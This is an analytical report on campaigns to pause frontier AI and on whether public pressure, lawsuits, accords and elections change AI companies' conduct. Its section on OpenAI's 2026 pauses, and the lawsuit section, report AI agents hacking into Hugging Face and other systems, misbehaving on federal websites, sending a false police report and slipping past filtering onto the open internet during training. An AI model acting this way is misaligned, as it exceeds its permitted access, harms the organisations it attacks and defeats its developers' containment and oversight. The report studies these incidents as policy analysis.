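| Pause letter, March 2023 | No training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | More than 30,000 signatures | None agreed to pause |
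| Statement on superintelligence, October 2025 | A ban on building superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it | More than 100,000 signatures | The leading companies carried on |
| Hunger strikes, September 2025 | Anthropic should leave the race to build AGI; Google DeepMind should promise to halt if its rivals did | Three people | Neither company made the commitment |
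| PauseAI's London march, February 2026 | A halt to more powerful models | About 300 people | No known concession |

An observer could easily mistake coincidence for success in the case of the 2023 letter. In April 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, so the company may have done roughly what the signatories wanted for part of those six months, but for its own reasons. Google spent the same months training Gemini, its answer to GPT-4, and Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, launched xAI that July.

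The hunger strikers asked for different things. Guido Reichstadter, who went without food for 30 days outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, wanted the company to stop building more powerful models. Michaël Trazzi, who fasted outside Google DeepMind in London for about a week, wanted its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to promise to stop if the other leading companies did the same. Trazzi's demand is much easier to grant because a company wouldn't fall behind its rivals by stopping when they do.

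Company leaders have since moved towards this conditional position. Hassabis said in a January 2026 interview at Davos that he would probably support a pause if every company and country joined. Anthropic called for a global pause in a blog post that June, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), though the company came closer to arguing that the world should have the option to pause. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reports that the heads of both OpenAI and Anthropic had called for a slowdown by late September.

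A company risks little by supporting a pause that depends on every other company joining, as long as nobody expects them all to agree. Meta's settlement with the states is a more serious version of the same idea, because Meta will owe about $5 billion more if its competitors accept equivalent limits. No AI company has attached a penalty to its support for a joint pause. Coordinating a pause also carries legal risk. A separate lawsuit accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

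### Which harms make people act

A March 2026 trial by Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest, may help explain why a movement that thinks everyone might die drew a crowd of only three hundred. The researchers registered their plan in advance, randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about harms from AI, and measured how willing they were to do something about those harms.

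Environmental damage scored 100 on the resulting index, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest score. The scores are relative, so 14 doesn't mean that 14% of people would act. More than a quarter of the participants also signed a real petition for AI regulation, which is better evidence than a stated intention. But regulation is a much weaker demand than a pause, which some of the signers might oppose.

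Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. People were also more willing to act on current harms to others they felt responsible for. The researchers didn't randomly make some participants angry, so people already inclined to act may simply have become angrier.

The result fits what has happened outside the laboratory. A petition in one small Pennsylvania town gathered more than 1,800 signatures against a proposed data centre and stopped it. The comparison is rough, because signing a petition is easier than marching, and a town can refuse a building permit but can't stop OpenAI from training a model. Still, a campaign that needs many supporters would probably do better to start with concerns about water bills or children than with the risk of extinction.

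Warnings about extinction may still be useful, despite the trial's results. The 2023 letter was partly meant to reach officials and other experts, who may respond to different arguments. Such warnings also don't seem to distract people from present harms. In experiments by the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, reading about existential risk raised concern about catastrophe without lowering concern about more immediate problems.

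### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 are the closest any company has come to what these campaigners want. The pauses came after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19–21 July | OpenAI notices suspicious activity, halts its hacking tests and traces the break-in to its own agents |
| 7 August | OpenAI decides that its coming model, Astra, may be critically dangerous at hacking, and slows its release |
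| 18 August | OpenAI reveals that it paused some training for two weeks |
| 20 September | An agent in training gets onto the open internet, and OpenAI stops that run |
| 25 September | OpenAI discloses that agents misbehaved on federal websites, and hours later announces a wider pause |
| 1 October | OpenAI resumes training |

The dates in July come from *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, which quotes OpenAI calling the break-in a "warning shot".

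OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the break-in and the early evidence about Astra as the reasons for the first pause, which Condon dates to July. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success, on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run and many other jobs involving Astra stayed on hold after that.

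OpenAI also placed a lasting burden on its own computing power and staff. It estimated that its new monitoring used computing power equal to about 20% of the work being monitored. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), staff who receive an alert must now pause the run unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

Most of the evidence fits OpenAI's explanation. The company had already acted on its own safety framework before the break-in, tightening its controls in June when its models neared the top danger level for biology, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*. It also stopped the activities that had gone wrong, such as letting models run code with a route to the internet, and restarted them as it fixed the faults. A company trying to satisfy the pause movement would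 have had more reason to stop making its models more capable. A company looking for credit would probably have announced the two-week pause at the start, but OpenAI disclosed it only on 18 August.

In mid-August, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). By 2 September, it had paused some training after its own incidents of hacking by rogue agents (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026). Campaigners had been pressing OpenAI and Anthropic for years, so their pressure can't easily explain why both paused that summer. The hacks explain the timing better, although OpenAI's pause may also have made it awkward for Anthropic to continue.

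Outsiders had some influence too. Both companies were preparing to go public, and another break-in could have frightened investors. Lawmakers and technical experts were asking for a slowdown. OpenAI also knew how its incidents looked. TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* describes a similar incident that the company didn't disclose at first, and its later promise to change how it reports such events. Scrutiny probably affected OpenAI's public disclosures more than the decision to pause.

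The September pause is harder to judge. OpenAI had assumed in its safety argument for the training run that the model couldn't reach the live internet. An agent then found a gap in the filtering and reached a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI had good reason to stop the run, and did. But it announced the wider pause, covering all its most capable models, five days later, the same day it disclosed the incidents on federal websites. Engineers may have needed those days to find out how far the problem went. Managers may also have been willing to accept a narrower pause if the news had been better that day.

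Florida, which also had a suit pending against OpenAI, asked the judge in September to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI replied that it had already paused training and wouldn't resume without more safeguards, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The reply shows that the pause was useful to OpenAI in the dispute, but it is weak evidence that Florida's request caused the pause.

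The incidents almost certainly triggered both pauses. Earlier advocacy may have made the pauses more likely, because safety researchers had spent years urging companies to set danger thresholds and to stop when a model reached one. If OpenAI had never written a framework with such thresholds, its managers might have found it easier to patch the fault and carry on. OpenAI's written promises were a poor guide to its behavior in this case, however. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that OpenAI had weakened or dropped its pledge to pause unilaterally, yet the company paused unilaterally within weeks.

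The pauses still fell far short of the campaigners' demand. The 2023 signatories wanted six months, but the two pauses lasted at most 25 days in total and covered only OpenAI. The first lasted two weeks. The second lasted 11 days counting from when OpenAI stopped the single run, or six from when it announced the wider pause. OpenAI has since released a more advanced version of Astra.

The safeguards have so far outlasted the pauses. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that OpenAI's most advanced models now train without live internet access. It also reports that on 22 October, three weeks after training resumed, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's systems. This suggests that OpenAI resumed training before its defences were complete. But the evaluators could report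 the vulnerabilities only because OpenAI had let them examine its systems, which is more than it allowed critics of its earlier testing.

OpenAI also wants to make the practice more formal. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published during the September pause, argues that developers should have to write structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It describes full safety cases, the evidence-based arguments used in aviation and nuclear power, as an aspiration. If OpenAI alone decides whether a document is good enough, commercial pressure could still weaken the standard.

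### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, while OpenAI's training was still paused, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. They agreed to commission outside safety checks and to track risks while training and deploying models. EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) notes that the accord set no mandatory timeline and no penalty.

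Reuters reported on 3 December that the White House had since added dates. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls, which would settle what the auditors should check, are due a month later, by 31 January 2027.

The pause movement is unlikely to have persuaded Trump. Days before the signing he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", and he thinks fears about AI are overblown, according to Condon. The hacks are a better explanation for the accord. OpenAI had just disclosed that its agents had misbehaved on federal websites, the midterm elections were five weeks away, and a voluntary accord let the president respond without slowing anyone down. The companies also had reasons to sign. They prefer one set of national rules to separate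 orders from several states, and a promise to hire auditors might weaken the case for a stricter law.

Public alarm very likely helped to produce the accord, but there is little evidence that campaigners shaped its terms, which do not limit what companies may build. Some companies were also already doing some of what the accord calls for. OpenAI, for example, had a safety team and had brought in METR before it signed. The deadline could lead to more change at SpaceX, whose AI business failed the Future of Life Institute's latest assessment.

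Based on public evidence, the 16 companies that made voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 and 2024 later scored an average of 53% for keeping them. The new promises are easier to check because they set a deadline of 31 December for having an auditor. But it matters more whether the auditor can examine unreleased models and publish the results. Outside approval can be worth little, as it was when PwC approved Facebook's privacy controls in 2017.

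### The suit to freeze frontier AI

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. They want a court to impose what the accord left out. The plaintiffs are the long-established consumer group Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. Their lawyers include Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, and Tyler Whitmer, who helped organise the campaign against OpenAI's restructuring.

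The plaintiffs want two court orders. The first would stop the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their best one on the day of the filing. The second would stop them from letting AI systems autonomously direct or carry out research into more capable AI. Existing products such as ChatGPT could stay on sale.

The plaintiffs rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. The law suits this case because it lets a judge order a company to stop before a catastrophe happens, when nobody could yet claim damages. However, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property to sue. The Irreplaceable Education Fund says it moved resources away from other work to deal with AI risks. That may be enough. In 2023, California's Supreme Court ruled that a doctors' association could sue the insurer Aetna because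 it had diverted staff time to respond to one of Aetna's policies.

Bot Mutiny lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful: letting AI improve itself, developing AGI or superintelligence, deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, deploying systems that hack other people's computers, and deploying systems that can escape their developers' control. The claim about hacking has the strongest legal basis because state and federal law already forbid it, although those laws usually require intent and no person told the agents to break in. No statute forbids building AGI, so the plaintiffs rely there on public nuisance, an old doctrine against activities that endanger the community.

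Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens by alleging that AI agents tried to hack a university's digital library, got into an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. These harms are recent and concrete, so opening with them fits the Social Change Lab's results. The headline of Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026) also fits those results, since it mentions bioweapons and cyberattacks but not extinction.

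The plaintiffs quote the companies' own leaders. Altman said in 2015 that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at about 25%. Anthropic told investors in November that a catastrophic AI incident might exceed what the entire insurance industry could cover.

Courts generally let plaintiffs use a company's own statements against it. These statements make it hard for the defendants to call the danger imaginary, but some carry more weight than others. Altman made the remark before OpenAI existed, and it sounds like a joke. Amodei's figure covers the future of AI, including misuse and other companies' models, so it doesn't measure the risk of anything Anthropic plans to build. Anthropic's warning to investors is more useful to the plaintiffs because a company can face liability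 for misleading statements in such a filing, although companies also list remote risks there to protect themselves.

No defendant had responded in court by 13 November, and no judge appears to have ruled on the case since, so the companies' defences are a matter of informed guesswork. They will probably argue that:

- the nonprofits have not suffered the kind of loss the law requires
- a trial judge shouldn't set national technology policy, which belongs to legislators
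- research and software are forms of speech that the First Amendment protects
- the feared catastrophe is too speculative to justify an order, and they have fixed the faults behind the recent incidents
- a freeze on five American companies would leave their foreign competitors free to continue

The second argument is probably the strongest. California's courts can decline to hear an unfair competition claim that would require them to decide complex economic policy, and whether to halt a whole technology is a very complex policy question. A judge would also need a way to tell whether one model is "more capable" than another. If a new model were better at mathematics but worse at hacking, the judge would have to specify in the order whether the company could release it.

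The plaintiffs have one encouraging precedent. In 2017 a California appeals court held paint manufacturers liable for a public nuisance because they had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing it was dangerous. But local governments brought that case, the paint was already in homes, and the court ordered the companies to pay for a clean-up without shutting down the industry.

A complete freeze is therefore very unlikely. A narrower order, such as one requiring better containment during training, is more plausible, though still a long way off. The companies may first try to move the case to federal court. A federal judge sent Florida's suit against OpenAI back to state court in September, about three months after the state sued, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026). Florida has also asked its court to declare ChatGPT a public nuisance,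 according to EPIC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, so that court could rule on the same legal question first.

Even an unlikely order can affect a company's decisions if it would cost enough. Suppose that a freeze would halve OpenAI's value of about $850 billion and that there is a 1% chance of one. The expected loss is

$$0.01 \times 0.5 \times 850 \text{ billion} = 4.25 \text{ billion dollars}$$

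The probability is invented, and managers may put it much closer to zero. But if they take the threat seriously at all, the cheapest way to reduce it is to prevent more hacks, because hacks are the plaintiffs' best evidence. The suit could then lead to better containment without slowing development. Anthropic had particular reason to pay attention because the plaintiffs filed a week before the company planned to list its shares in an offering worth up to $64.35 billion.

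### Opinion, elections and bills

Campaigners often say that the real purpose of a letter or a march is to change politics. This is a reasonable defence of the pause movement. If competition keeps any company from stopping alone, the movement's best hope is a law that binds all of them, and whether one company stops is a poor test of its success. But the defence carries a risk that Gerald Rosenberg raised about lawsuits, that almost any failure can count as a success if it "raised awareness".

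California offers firmer evidence, because advocates worried about catastrophe helped to win a binding law there after the companies had ignored their letters. In 2024 the legislature passed a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down. One sponsor was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had organised a 2023 statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The governor vetoed the bill. A milder successor, backed by another of the original sponsors, the youth group Encode, became law in 2025. It allows fines when large developers violate their own safety frameworks, but it mostly requires disclosure and doesn't stop anyone from building a more powerful model.

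Congress is now considering stronger measures. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published in the AI policy publication Transformer (December 2026), describes three proposals that would each let the federal government block dangerous models. One of them, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Those limits are closer to the pause movement's demand than anything a company has offered. The campaigns may have contributed to these proposals, but the summer's hacks are a strong alternative explanation. The best evidence of the campaigns' influence would be early drafts that used their definitions, or sponsors who had supported limits before July 2026.

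Elections are weaker evidence. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026), Transformer judged that the midterms had made strong AI legislation much more likely and that campaign groups favouring AI safety had done well, but that AI had decided few votes outside some local contests and ballot measures. Voters were angry about electricity bills and data centres, which is consistent with the Social Change Lab's trial, and politicians elected on those complaints may have no view on superintelligence.

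A movement that wants every company to stop is better judged by its indirect effects, provided its supporters say in advance which effects they expect. By that standard, the SAFE AI Act is worth watching. Trump would first have to sign it, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

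## When pressure worked, when it failed and what it cost

The table compares eight cases, from facial analysis to the campaign for a halt. All but the last have won a clear concession from a company. Cases that contained separate disputes have two rows. Where no product was involved, a "working change" means the company changed its conduct as well as its policy. The "rival explanation" is the strongest other reason that could explain the concession, including another kind of pressure.

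| Case | Demand | Main pressure | Time to first concession | Highest level reached | Strongest rival explanation | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facial analysis | Fix errors on darker-skinned women | Public audit | 66 days (IBM) | Working change | Upgrades already planned | Unknown after August 2018 |
| Meta | Protect children on Instagram | State lawsuits | 11 months (Teen Accounts) | Working change, in part | A child-safety bill in Congress | Most terms of the court order run for ten years |
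| Character.AI | Protect minors from harmful chats | Family lawsuits | Same day; 12 months for the ban | Working change, easy to evade | Regulators' inquiries | A year so far, but a buyer could end it |
| ChatGPT and suicide | Age checks, parental controls and alerts | A family's lawsuit | 34 days | Working change | Controls already planned | 14 months so far |
| Grok | Stop undressing people in photographs | Threats of national bans | About 4 days after Ofcom's demand | Working change on X, little elsewhere | Bad publicity | Partly |
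| OpenAI's exit agreements | Let former staff criticise the company | Leak to the press | 1 day | Working change | A fix already under way | Apparently |
| OpenAI's restructuring | Keep the nonprofit in control | State attorneys general | About 4 months after the plan | Written rule | Defence against a takeover | 13 months so far |
| Google and Project Maven | Give up the contract and all warfare technology | Staff protest | Under 2 months | Working change | Contract due to end anyway | The pledge lasted 6 years and 8 months |
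| OpenAI and the Pentagon | Limit surveillance and autonomous weapons | Boycott and staff protest | 3 days | Written rule at most | Legal experts' criticism | Outsiders can't check |
| Halting frontier AI | Stop building more powerful models | Letters and marches | None | None | Break-ins by AI agents explain OpenAI's pauses | The pauses totalled at most 25 days |

No case in the table has a measured fall in harm. The facial analysis audit comes closest, because outsiders measured a drop in errors, but nobody counted how many people the errors had hurt.

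The short times are partly due to the starting date used. X's time is counted from Ofcom's demand, not from May 2025, when the requests began to surface. Quick concessions also tended to be easy ones. The three fastest took between one and four days and involved only an apology, some new contract wording and a paywall. This excludes Character.AI's measures on the day of the first suit, because the suit came too late to have caused them.

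### Forty-three disputes over AI

Pi and colleagues' study of 43 disputes allows a broader comparison. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, for words such as "protest" and "lawsuit", and added cases from the news and two earlier studies. From the resulting 87 candidates, they kept disputes in which identifiable people had made specific demands of an identifiable company or agency, leaving out manifestos and general arguments online. One researcher coded every case and two others each checked half. The coder and checkers disagreed about 12 cases, mostly because the checker had found evidence the coder had missed.

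The researchers sorted the ways that institutions pushed back into six kinds. The right-hand column adds similar behaviour from the eight cases.

| Response | Example from the 43 disputes | Similar behaviour by an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Denying responsibility | Air Canada argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity | OpenAI told a court that Adam Raine had broken its terms of use |
| Denying or playing down harm | Cruise left out of its first report that its robotaxi had dragged a pedestrian | Musk said he knew of no naked underage images from Grok |
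| Blocking the challenge | Clearview AI argued that an Illinois privacy law didn't cover a New York company | OpenAI made departing staff promise not to criticise it |
| Defending the system | Boris Johnson called Britain's exam-grading algorithm "robust" | OpenAI praised the guardrails in its first Pentagon deal |
| Secrecy | Confidentiality agreements stopped officials in a Missouri town from telling residents about a planned data centre | Character.AI and Google kept their settlements with families confidential |
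| Partial or delayed concessions | Amazon appealed against a French fine for monitoring workers and carried on meanwhile | X limited Grok's image tool to paying users |

The last category is hard to apply fairly because it requires assuming a motive. Outsiders can't easily distinguish a company whose engineers can fix only half of a problem in a month from one whose managers hope their critics will lose interest.

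Thirteen of the 43 disputes ended within the year they began, but three of those, including the pause letter and the hunger strike outside Anthropic, brought no real change.

### How well the five factors fit

Pi and colleagues found five factors that influenced outcomes: whether people could trace the harm to a particular institution, whether challengers formed a visible coalition, how much the target would lose by giving in, whether anyone could enforce a change, and how challengers framed their demands. Their 43 disputes include Meta, Character.AI, Maven and the pause letter, so those rows aren't an independent test of the factors. The other six rows are a fairer test, but six is a small sample.

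How much a company had to give up best explains whether pressure worked. OpenAI dropped a threat to take away equity, which it said it had never carried out, and Google gave up a contract worth a few million dollars, but no company has agreed to stop developing its main product. The size of the threat also matters, since Character.AI, X and Meta all gave up something valuable when courts or governments could take more. Character.AI withdrew its main product from about a tenth of its American accounts, a larger concession than Pi and colleagues imply when they describe its age checks as a readily available alternative.

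Reasoning based on this factor can become circular. If observers call a concession a small burden because the company made it, no case could count against the theory. A proper test would estimate the burden before the company responds.

Companies can also sign contracts that make it harder to give in to later pressure. According to Pi and colleagues, the Nimbus contract bars Google and Amazon from responding to a boycott by withdrawing service from the Israeli government. The Nimbus protesters were therefore asking Google to break a contract, while the Maven protesters only needed it to let one expire.

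The traceable-harm explanation fits the ChatGPT and Grok cases, where critics could point to a particular conversation or picture. It fits OpenAI's restructuring badly, because the feared harm was in the future and the plan was central to the company's fundraising. Pi and colleagues blame that combination for the failure of the pause letter, yet OpenAI changed its plan in about four months because two attorneys general could have blocked it. The restructuring suggests that strength in one factor can sometimes make up for weakness in another, although Pi and colleagues argue that it can't.

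Of the factors considered, coalitions explain these outcomes least well. OpenAI introduced parental controls 34 days after a single family sued, and it dropped the exit agreements after a leak to one news site, but more than 30,000 people signed a call for a pause that did not happen. Pi and colleagues accept that a coalition is not enough by itself. A coalition may matter more in a dispute that lasts for years, such as the states' case against Meta, because its members can share the work.

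Enforcement seems to affect how long a change lasts more than how soon it comes, as the contrast between Meta's court order and Google's weapons pledge suggests. Pi and colleagues record Maven as a dispute that ended in reform in 2018 and don't mention that Google later dropped the pledge. They also count San Francisco's 2019 ban on facial recognition as a reform, although voters loosened the city's oversight of police surveillance in 2024. OpenAI's parental controls are an exception so far, since they have lasted 14 months without a court order. But families and ten states are still suing OpenAI, so removing the controls would be risky.

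Framing is the hardest factor to test, because almost any successful campaign looks well framed afterwards. The best evidence is the Character.AI ruling, which allowed the mother's claims about design to proceed but not her claims about ideas. Both sets of claims rested on the same facts, so the framing must have made the difference.

### Disputes that never made the news

The researchers coded 30 of the 43 disputes (70%) as producing at least one concrete change, such as compensation, a repaired system or a new policy. In Brayden King's data, only about 25% of boycotts won a concession. The two samples differ in many ways, and lawsuits may work better than boycotts, but much of the gap probably comes from how the researchers found their cases. They used two earlier studies, and the one they cite for 14 of the 43 disputes was about decisions to abandon algorithms, so it would include many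 successful challenges.

News coverage can distort the apparent success rate in the same way. Suppose, hypothetically, that people make 1,000 demands of AI companies and win 100 of them. If reporters cover half of the wins and one in 20 of the failures, the news will contain 50 wins and 45 failures. A researcher who relied on that coverage would estimate a success rate of 53%, when the true rate was 10%.

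The bias can also run the other way. If a company fixes a fault after one private email, the press has no dispute to report, so samples drawn from the news miss some of the easiest successes. Nobody knows which effect is larger.

A more basic problem is that every dispute in such a sample received some publicity, so researchers can't use the sample to measure how much publicity helps. To do that, they would need to follow complaints from the day people make them, before anyone knows which will become news. Pi and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only visible disputes, and call their work exploratory. The eight cases in the comparison table also all made national news, so readers can't tell from them how often pressure works.

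### Whether pressure discourages disclosure

Pressure has drawbacks even when it succeeds. In August 2021 Apple announced that it would scan photos on users' phones for images of child sexual abuse. Privacy groups objected, and Apple paused the plan the next month and later cancelled it. Pi and colleagues list this challenge among the successful ones, but a child-safety campaigner could reasonably count the outcome as a loss.

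A more general worry is that campaigns punish the companies that say most about their risks. *Being mindful of the incentives created by pressure campaigns*, an online essay by someone who had campaigned for cage-free eggs, discusses adverts that quoted AI executives' warnings of catastrophe to attack their companies' safety policies. If a frank warning or an imperfect policy causes a company more trouble than silence would, its executives have a reason to keep quiet. The essay favours the approach of animal-welfare groups that publicly praise a company for moving ahead of its competitors, even if it still has a long way to go.

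Some readers defended the adverts. One argued that if executives think their work might cause a catastrophe and carry on anyway, the public should know and would be right to be angry. Another doubted that executives would go quiet, because their rivals would then dominate the debate. This reader also suggested that some groups could praise companies while others attacked them, but later conceded that attacking a small improvement doesn't help.

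Opponents use companies' own disclosures against them. In a subpoena to OpenAI, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) defined the July break-in partly by OpenAI's description of it in a blog post. The nonprofits suing for a halt quote Anthropic's warning to its investors. According to Stanciuc (2026), the Federal Trade Commission demanded records on safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026. Both companies had disclosed that their agents had hacked other organisations.

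But officials would presumably want to investigate such hacking however they learned of it. Hugging Face also published its own report on the July break-in, so OpenAI couldn't have kept it secret by saying nothing.

There is less evidence that the pressure reduces what companies disclose. OpenAI was still disclosing new incidents when California's attorney general subpoenaed it around the start of October, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. Companies' transparency scores fell in 2025, but this is weak evidence of such an effect because the drop came partly from a change in method.

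But companies do have an incentive to hide problems, as the lawsuits that followed public reports of faulty medical devices suggest. Campaigners can reduce this incentive by also criticising companies that stay silent, as PauseAI did when Google was late to publish a model card. A law requiring every company to report incidents would help more, because a company that reported honestly would no longer stand out.

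### Subpoenas to OpenAI's critics

Companies can also burden their critics with legal demands. In 2025 OpenAI used Elon Musk's lawsuit against it to subpoena at least seven nonprofits, most of which had criticised its restructuring. One was The Midas Project, a watchdog whose only employee was its founder, Tyler Johnston. OpenAI demanded the names of all the group's funders, how much each had given and when, and any documents about OpenAI's governance, according to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025).

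Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company was defending itself against Musk and found it suspicious that several groups had opposed its restructuring after he sued. This raised questions about "who was funding them and whether there was any coordination", according to *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (Zeff, 2025).

It was reasonable for OpenAI to ask whether Musk was paying its critics, particularly Encode, which had filed a brief in his case. But OpenAI also asked Encode for its communications about SB 53, a California AI safety bill that Encode supported, and it is hard to see how those would reveal Musk's influence over the restructuring. Another nonprofit, the San Francisco Foundation, said it had told OpenAI months earlier that it had no ties to Musk. OpenAI's head of mission alignment, Joshua Achiam, also criticized the requests, writing publicly that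 "this doesn't seem great".

The court had doubts about how much information OpenAI was seeking in the case. In August 2025, a magistrate judge blocked OpenAI from inquiring further into Musk's bid for the company and Meta's possible role in it (Koenig, 2025, *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*). The order did not decide whether the subpoenas to the nonprofits were proper.

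A subpoena can burden a small group even when the group can resist it. Johnston avoided handing over everything OpenAI wanted, but insurers then refused to cover The Midas Project against legal costs, and at least one insurer cited the dispute. Encode, which had three staff, found lawyers who worked for free, and it said this saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Many nonprofit leaders would speak to Zeff only anonymously because they feared retaliation.

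The subpoenas did not silence OpenAI's best-known critics. SB 53 became law, and the Future of Life Institute, which also received a subpoena, still grades OpenAI's safety. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, said in October 2025 that OpenAI meant to deter other nonprofits. Thirteen months later, his group joined the suit to halt frontier development. But these examples can't show that the subpoenas had no effect, because a group that decided not to criticise OpenAI would have left no public trace.

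### Money in elections

People with a stake in AI companies have also spent heavily on elections, mostly through super PACs. These American political groups can raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, which opposes stricter AI regulation, launched in August 2025 with money from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and investors in the company. It had raised more than $75 million by June 2026, according to WYSU (2026).

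The industry was divided. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to Public First, a rival network that wants tighter rules. Anthropic itself gave $20 million to a related nonprofit on condition that the nonprofit not spend it on elections, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) used federal records to show that the two networks spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries. About 42% of that went to supporting or opposing Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written a bill to regulate AI. Bores lost in June, but both sides had spent money on the race, so the total doesn't show how much the industry's opposition contributed to his defeat. Bores told reporters that the spending had drawn attention to AI, according to *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

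The networks became more cautious after the primaries, and by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to competitive general-election races. Sledge reports that observers attributed this to public anger about data centres and jobs. Most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs then lost in November, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

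Campaigners may not have provoked this spending. Leading the Future followed the cryptocurrency industry's 2024 model, and its donors might have tried to influence Congress even if nobody had marched or sued. The money may also have had effects beyond the election results, because a legislator who watched Bores lose could decide not to sponsor an AI bill. The November results probably weakened that deterrent. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) makes a similar point about cryptocurrency, whose influence in Congress depended partly on legislators' fear of its money.

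### Whether lawsuits divert safety staff

Lawsuits over teenagers' use of chatbots might lead companies to neglect dangers that have no plaintiffs yet, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon. The eight cases provide no direct evidence for or against this. To test it, researchers would need to know how many people and how much computing power a company assigned to each kind of risk before and after a lawsuit.

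Pressure over child safety could plausibly divert some attention and staff from other safety work. Senior managers have limited time, and a team that must finish parental controls in a month may borrow engineers from other projects. But the specialists who test models for dangerous biology are not the obvious people to design an age check, and a company that is being sued can hire more staff for child protection instead of moving people from other work.

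No public evidence connects the disputed closure of OpenAI's preparedness team in July 2026 to the families' suits, so the closure is not proof of diversion.

Visible harm can also draw attention to less visible risks. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI improved the containment of its most advanced models, which should also help against many other kinds of failure, including more dangerous ones. The effect on other risks probably depends on the safeguard, since a crisis hotline, for example, does nothing to stop someone from building a weapon.
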